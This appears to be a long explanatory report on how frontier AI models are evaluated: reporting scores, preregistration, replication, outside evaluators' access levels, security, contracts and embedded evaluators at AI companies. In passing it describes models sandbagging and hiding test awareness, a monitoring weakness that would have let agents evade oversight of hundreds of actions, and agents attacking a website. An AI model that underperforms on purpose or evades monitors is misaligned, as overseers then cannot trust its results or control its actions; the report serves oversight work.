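A missing detail can change what a score seems to mean. The o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI's result suggested no progress between the two models, while SecureBio's showed a clear improvement.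 (OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report.)

The Gemini report compared the model only with its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. That result is much more alarming than a modest improvement over an older Gemini.

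The study covers only three reports, which the researchers chose partly because they were unusually detailed. All three came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether companies follow the standard now that it exists. McCaslin helped write both the standard and the study. STREAM is a checklist that rewards disclosure, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test thoroughly. It also leaves out human uplift trials, which may be the most informative tests in biology.

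The government institutes agree that evaluators should describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists, but they haven't agreed on how flexible a common template should be. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers more kinds of test than STREAM does and treats documentation as the last of four stages, after design, implementation and execution.

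The evaluator also has to share the code and the setup details that its logs should already record, so that others can repeat the work. Ndzomga recommends a plain table with one row for each agent and task, listing the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Such a table takes almost no work to produce and lets readers calculate a paired comparison between two models. Liu would add the share of runs that the grader scored. Reporting that share would have made HAL's problem obvious at once, because the share was 98 percent for one agent and 51 percent for the other.

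Version numbers are useful, but a release that looks minor can still change rankings. In the Network's suggested scheme, a change in the last digit means a bug fix. The grader fix in version 1.0.1 of τ²-bench was correct and openly announced, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth on one leaderboard. Liu therefore recommends that maintainers regrade the same saved runs with both versions and publish the differences.

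### Deciding before the results are in

*Preregistration* means writing down the research plan before collecting data. The Network calls it best practice for evaluations. In a demanding version it describes, the team reviews and approves both the experiments and a draft report of the results before starting to set up the model. Writing the report early forces the team to decide what it would conclude from a high, middling or low score.

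When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a standard rule for counting cheating and also published the estimates under two other rules, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. An evaluator without a standard rule could have picked whichever estimate suited it. A registered plan should therefore specify how to treat cheating, refusals, crashes and runs in which the model recognises the test.

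Elicitation is hard to plan in advance because nobody knows which prompts will work. The evaluator can leave that stage open and register the final test after tuning ends, before anyone runs the held-out tasks. If an unexpected fault then forces a change, the report should give the results with and without that change where possible.

Publishing the plan for a dangerous test could reveal too much. The evaluator can instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the plan, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone edits it. A reviewer who later receives the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan is the original. An evaluator could still register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so a third party should keep a list of every plan registered.

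### Repeating a test and testing jointly

Other teams can check a result at three levels of effort. They can regrade the saved transcripts, which takes little work and reveals grading faults, as Liu's audit showed. They can rerun the test, which also shows how much the result depends on chance, the provider and the setup. Or they can build a different test of the same ability. This takes the most work, but it is the only check that can show whether the conclusion holds beyond the original tasks.

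Governments have begun to test models together. Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Joint tests spread the cost and bring in more languages. If the teams plan for it, they can also measure how much a result depends on who runs the test.

Suppose Team A reports that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and Team B, using its own setup, reports 55. The totals don't show why. If Team B grades Team A's transcripts and passes 50 of them, the graders account for ten of the fifteen points. The other five come from differences in the runs, and with 100 tasks that could easily be chance. The teams can then spend a few hours examining the transcripts on which their graders disagreed, of which there are at least ten.

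The Network's guidance suggests that teams that want to compare results should always use the same scoring rules and graders. Using the same prompts and settings as well is best for finding out whether a result is repeatable, but having each team do its own elicitation is better for finding out how capable the model is.

Teams that all use the same grader, however, will also share its mistakes. If ten institutes had each run HAL's airline test with the original software, all ten would have found the general agent much worse, and their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation. At least one team in a joint exercise should therefore write its own grader from the written rules and apply it to everyone's transcripts.

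## What access to the model outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can write their own tasks and graders, but only the developer can give them a model before its release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things a developer can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time to work with it. Plenty of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A team that can only send prompts will struggle to find a *backdoor* (behaviour that a secret phrase sets off), even with the full training data.

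### What each kind of access makes possible

*Black-box* access lets evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the numbers inside the model, and often the ability to fine-tune it. *White-box* access lets evaluators read and change the model's internal states. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, so evaluators should ask for the specific kinds of access they need.

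| Access | What evaluators can do with it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filters off, or a version without refusals (black-box) | Tell a refusal from a lack of skill | This version may differ from the released one in other ways |
| Full written reasoning (black-box) | See whether the model mentions a test or plans to deceive | The model may recognise a test without writing so |
| Checkpoints, copies saved during training (black-box) | Find out when a behaviour appeared | An early copy may behave unlike the finished model |
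| Log-probabilities (grey-box) | Calculate how likely a given answer is | The result covers only the wording they checked |
| Fine-tuning (grey-box) | Remove refusals and some sandbagging | Training may add a skill instead of revealing one |
| Reading activations (grey-box or white-box) | Look for test awareness that the model doesn't state | A probe may respond to the style of the text |
| Changing activations (white-box) | Suppress a suspected belief and see what the model does | The change may damage the model |

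Log-probabilities show how deeper access can save work. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

If each of the ten tokens in a harmful answer has a 25 percent chance, the model will write that answer about once in a million attempts. An evaluator who can only sample would need about 3 million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while one with log-probabilities can calculate the rate in a single pass. Other wordings may be just as harmful, so the overall rate of harmful answers may be higher.

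Log-probabilities also remove the variation between runs on multiple-choice tests. In the earlier example of a 100-task test, that would reduce the standard error from 4.9 to 2.8 points without repeat runs. This works only if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

Outside evaluators can't answer some questions with black-box access alone. Apollo Research says its experiment with OpenAI on o3 required editing the model's written reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't allow. It also cites an Anthropic method that translates activations into text. The translations showed signs of test awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. A black-box evaluator would have missed all of these cases and couldn't have checked whether the translations were right.

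### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: the training data, the setup in which customers will use the model, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. For example, an evaluator who reads the system prompt may find that the model failed a question because it had instructions not to answer.

What a company reveals about its own tests can range from a yes-or-no statement to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to judge whether the internal tests were any good.

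The access evaluators need also depends on their job. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes confirming a company's tests from running independent ones. To confirm a test, outsiders need its exact prompts and scoring rules. To repeat it, they also need a model nearly identical to the one the company tested. Independent testers typically need to work more directly with the model.

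### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues combine the three things into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, full reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients (how the output responds to each internal number), the filters themselves |
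| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool configurations, methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets, scaffold design, full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
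| Standard in the Code, as the authors read it | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is an interpretation, because the EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it and does not use these levels. Its clearest clause on access, Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They can provide this access over the internet, on site, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe to an existing one, or safer.

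The Code's appendices cover testing during the full risk assessment. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, companies must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The summary gives activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities) as examples of access. Apollo Research describes the same list as access for in-house evaluators, which companies should provide "as appropriate". A company could therefore argue that outsiders don't need activations for a particular test.

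Charnock and colleagues argue that if companies must share versions without safety measures after release, they probably have to do so before release too, since the cost and security risk are similar. This is plausible, but Measure 3.5 doesn't state it. They also base their access levels partly on what companies have already done, which lets companies keep requirements low by sharing little. For instance, AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because no company appears to have disclosed more.

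*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same levels but moves raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. Apollo Research's proposed minimum includes fine-tuning and activations, so it extends from AL1 into AL3. A contract that promises "AL1 access" should therefore also list the items it covers.

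The Code may at least produce a better record of what companies provide. Companies must tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave to internal and outside evaluators, or arrange for the outside evaluators to report this directly. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

### What companies have granted

For models released in 2025, the public record comes from system cards, evaluators' reports and a survey of companies by the Future of Life Institute.

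| Model | Longest reported testing window before release | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week or less (AISI's access began on 22 September) | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Filters off, a version without refusals, early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Filters off |
| Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | A version without refusals or filters |

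The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai reported giving outsiders unlimited queries to a version of GLM-4.6 that doesn't refuse requests.

Only Grok-4's window clearly exceeded 20 business days. That figure comes from xAI's own survey answer, in which the company didn't name the evaluators, and it conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' statement that no company appears to have allowed more than 20 days. For GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, each row gives the longest window and the deepest access that any evaluator received, so the typical outsider probably got less. The longest window and the deepest access may not have gone to the same evaluator.

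A few government bodies and research partners have had deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with design details and known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier companies on tests before release, but in May it was still asking for the steering tools that Anthropic had used internally on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

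### What doesn't fit into a week

In five working days, a team with finished tests can run them, try some obvious ways around the safeguards and report clear failures. That may be enough for a minor update. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. If a team reads the transcripts on the last day and finds a broken tool, it has no time to fix the tool and correct the score.

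Tests for sandbagging don't fit in the time available either. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the investigators had 160 person-hours, a full working week for four people, and still misjudged most of the models.

Query limits can further reduce how much testing fits in the window. Google and xAI reported such limits. AISI's hacking tests allow up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks could use 17.75 billion tokens. If a developer capped evaluators at 1 million tokens a minute (an invented figure), the full set could take 12 days.

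Besides costing more, a longer access window gives the developer more time to change the model, so evaluators may spend four weeks testing a version that nobody will use. Giving them early access to build their tests, then a shorter period with the final version, would reduce this problem.

### What developers stand to lose

If someone steals even one copy of a model's weights, the developer can't recall it, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

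Evaluators can also leak trade secrets without stealing the weights. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture. Someone who tests models for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Detailed reports on safeguards would help an attacker get past them. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator, or anyone who stole an evaluator's password, plan a cyberattack.

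These risks grow with the number of evaluators. If each of ten organisations had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18 percent. Providing access also takes time from security staff and engineers, and a long test can delay the release.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to prove their security first and to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for independent tests. The principle is sensible, but the company usually decides what is necessary, and it has an interest in defining that narrowly, whereas evaluators have an interest in defining it broadly.

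Hurel and colleagues tried to make this argument more specific by rating, with 39 experts, how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and leaked passwords. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. But for getting around safeguards, they rated ordinary queries "high" and reading the internals only "medium". Black-box access therefore also needs protection, and a company can't rank every risk by how deep the access goes.

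The authors call the ratings indicative. The ratings are based on expert opinion and published incidents, many of which did not involve evaluators, and they are not probabilities of a breach. Google supported the project, though the report argues for enabling outside evaluation.

### Ways to give access safely

Developers can provide most of AL1 and AL2 without handing over the weights. The evaluator can send requests to the developer's servers, which return outputs, log-probabilities or the results of fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for this reason. The remaining risks are mainly misuse and leaked secrets, and there are several ways to reduce them.

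| Method | How it protects both sides | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access through the developer's servers | Evaluators get only the tools their test requires, on accounts that expire | In use for black-box tests, with some precedents for grey-box ones |
| On-site work | Evaluators use the company's machines and read documents in a supervised room | Routine in other regulated industries, new for frontier AI |
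| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer | Promising, but burdensome to run: all parties have had to be online at once |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company proves that a certain model produced a result without revealing the model | Needs to become much more efficient for large computations |

Working on site is probably the most practical way to do white-box testing today, because it needs no new cryptography. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic began hosting in 2026 could try it. But evaluators would have to reveal more of their methods to the company, and a small team may not be able to send people away for weeks.

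Security can also conflict with the evaluator's privacy. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review query patterns to catch theft. But the Code restricts what companies may do with evaluators' results, and a developer that reads the questions could train on them. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Z.ai have said they don't retain the content of outside tests, and OpenAI has offered this on request where feasible. A company could instead record only how many requests each account sent and when. That would reveal large-scale copying but could miss a single dangerous question.

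### Is the tested model the one customers get?

An evaluation loses much of its value if the company then releases a different model. xAI said that it released the same version of Grok-4 that went through the final round of tests. An evaluator with black-box access can't confirm such a statement directly, but there are several partial checks:

- *Repeat the test.* After release, the evaluator can send the same private prompts through an ordinary customer account, so that the company can't give them special treatment. Suppose a behaviour appears in about 10 percent of runs. With 300 runs before release and 300 after, only a change of roughly 5 points or more would stand out from chance.
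- *Compare log-probabilities.* The same model on the same prompt should give almost the same numbers each time, apart from small rounding differences. A few prompts can therefore reveal a change that hundreds of ordinary answers would miss.
- *Compare hashes.* The company can register a cryptographic hash of the weights before the test. An inspector then has to calculate the hash again on the servers that answer customers, because a hash of a file in storage doesn't show which model is running. Secure hardware could do this automatically.

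A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but it doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or tools, which can also change behaviour. Compressing the weights changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A version without refusals differs from the product by design, so the company should explain how it made that version, and the evaluator should test both. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping the tested version available after updates so others can repeat the work.

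### Measuring what deeper access adds

The dispute between developers and evaluators depends on how many more problems outsiders find with each level of access. Charnock and colleagues leave this question for future research, and their evidence for white-box methods comes mostly from open models, which researchers can study however they like. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game comes close to testing it, but the investigators received extra time along with permission to train the models, so their small improvement could have come from either, or from luck.

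A better experiment would start with copies of an open model, some with a hidden fault and some without. Researchers would randomly assign evaluators to AL1, AL2 or AL3, give everyone the same number of hours, and count the faults they found and their false alarms. If evaluators found 40 percent of the faults at AL1 and 70 percent at AL2, the study would need about 40 faulty models at each level for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 160 person-hours each, those 120 audits would take about ten years of one person's work, and auditing the models without faults would add to that. Automated auditors could make a first version possible with much less human labor.

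Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a developer should also try this on a real model before release. One team would start at AL1 and then move to AL2 and AL3, registering its conclusions at each level before moving on. A second team would stay at AL1 for the whole period, to show how much of the first team's progress came from having more time. If the second team found nearly everything the first team did, the developer would have a good argument for keeping the model's internals closed. If it missed something serious, regulators would have a concrete reason to require deeper access for similar models.

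## Contracts, funding and publication rights of outside evaluators

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that it found no case of a company's model switching off its own monitoring. If the company chose which logs the evaluator read, the finding covers only those logs. If the company could also have blocked the report, readers should trust the finding less, because they don't know how many other reports it blocked. Say a company commissions ten reviews, four of them find a serious problem, and the company blocks three of those four. The public then sees a serious problem in one of seven reviews (14 percent) instead of four of ten (40 percent).

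Other contract terms can also limit an evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator who may speak only to approved staff is less likely to learn that other logs exist. One who depends on the company for funding or future invitations has a reason to soften the report. Redactions do less harm if the evaluator may disclose them, because readers know that some evidence is missing.

### Approval, redaction and the right to publish

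Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without that approval. The top tier adds access like an employee's, and so far METR is its only member.

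OpenAI kept more control when METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors its agents. Each organization sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary includes the worst weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

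The right to publish matters most when the evaluator disagrees with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about risk. A company with a veto over publication could have kept that review private.

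### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company, usually on its equipment, and can see documents and systems that outsiders normally can't. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

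Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four arrangements on 16 November. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi quotes the OpenAI and Apollo Research announcements at length.

| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Not specified | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether they were justified |
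| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people) | Four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Approved staff. If others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Information from staff needs attestation or independent proof |
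| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A second review, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Not specified | METR may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say if they affected its conclusions. No published results on internal-only models |
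| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience | Goodfire will publish some findings. Detailed terms not specified |

An *attestation* is OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee has told Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it confirms the gap independently or if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Asking for confirmation is reasonable because employees make mistakes, but OpenAI could also use the rule to keep a true and damaging statement out of the report when no document proves it.

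Transluce can't publish results about a model while it is only in internal use, which can last for months before the public gets it. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see them.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators might leak them to competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team's work is also hidden from other METR staff, even those on other Anthropic projects. The worry about leaks is plausible because METR now has agreements with both companies. Earlier in 2026, attackers also stole one of METR's access keys for public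 models, although METR's *Updates* says METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

OpenAI says that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"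 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, so he is not a neutral source, but he knows how the company deals with evaluators.

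The critics are right that the terms don't match the pledge. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is less clear that OpenAI has given up on the pledge, because the company and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to what both companies promised, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. Three researchers had six days on site in total and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they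 considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgement.

### A worked case: how fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project was separate from the embedded team and had looser redaction rules, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

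METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It examined computing power, staffing, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the team's judgement, and some members disagreed. METR also made a statistical estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests. It found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards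 Potential RSI in 2027*.

The interval doesn't account for every choice made in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The choice of baseline may explain part of this. As an invented example, suppose the index now rises by 19 points a year. That is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10 points, but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 13.5. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

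METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI's help. To test that estimate, a reader would need to rule out other causes, such as better algorithms or more staff. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

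Readers can still see how the estimate changes with the method, and can compare the scores of released models with outside tests. METR also lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But outsiders can't rerun the tests on unreleased models, which affect the estimate. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it had data on newer models. Outsiders will be able to check part of the estimate once Anthropic releases those models, but the redacted evidence on bottlenecks may remain uncheckable. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

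Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from all outsiders. A government institute could read the full report of about 100 pages in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's estimate.

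Readers who have to take METR's word can judge its independence by its record. Besides its criticism in May, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate of Anthropic's pace is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may have been pleased to hear that its progress had doubled.

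### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for assessing companies. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot either. However, OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and companies have given METR access and tokens that it also uses for its own research and engineering.

Access to a developer's models can make an evaluator dependent on the developer even when no money changes hands. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models, and 12 of them were partnerships with developers. A developer that dislikes a report can decline the next partnership. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose main work requires early access to Anthropic's models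 can hardly be fully independent of it operationally.

Goodfire is in the weakest position of the five evaluators to act as an outside check. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat its findings more like a supplier's than an auditor's.

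The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot, and it has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Documenting poor terms doesn't improve them, but if all evaluators did it in the same format, readers could quickly see which reports a company had been able to veto.

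Other proposals would stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Under *pooled funding*, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would select and pay the evaluators. With public funding, the money would come from taxes, as it does for the government institutes.

Some evidence for pooling comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, it is unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from pooling. The results also may not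 carry over to AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive.

Even with a common fund, evaluators would need developers to grant them access or a law to require it. Public funding creates its own conflict of interest, because a government that wants its AI companies to succeed may pressure its institute.

### Evaluators without a contract

Researchers without an agreement have to test the public product through an ordinary account. Many safety tests involve trying to get around safeguards, which terms of service often forbid. The company can close the researcher's account and might sue in some circumstances. For example, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce images from films.

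Account bans can't stop outsiders from evaluating models with public weights, because anyone can run those models on their own machines. The three evaluations that METR lists as having no company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which publish their weights. Legal protection for research therefore matters most for models that companies keep on their own servers.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer outside researchers two safe harbours. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to close those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer an independent appeal. Companies might fear that attackers would pose as researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants.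 Vetting would reduce this risk but might exclude people without the right connections.

American law only partly protects outside evaluators. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover tests for deceptive output, and it doesn't bind companies. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing technical protections, in part because it found that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban. Neither the policy nor an exemption would stop a company from closing an evaluator's account.

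### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. In Europe, companies that follow the Code of Practice must give outside evaluators appropriate access, with the exceptions described in the previous section.

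The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several American AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, though they fall short of Altman's pledge. A company could meet an audit law just as narrowly if the law let it choose the auditor, limit the scope and redact the result.
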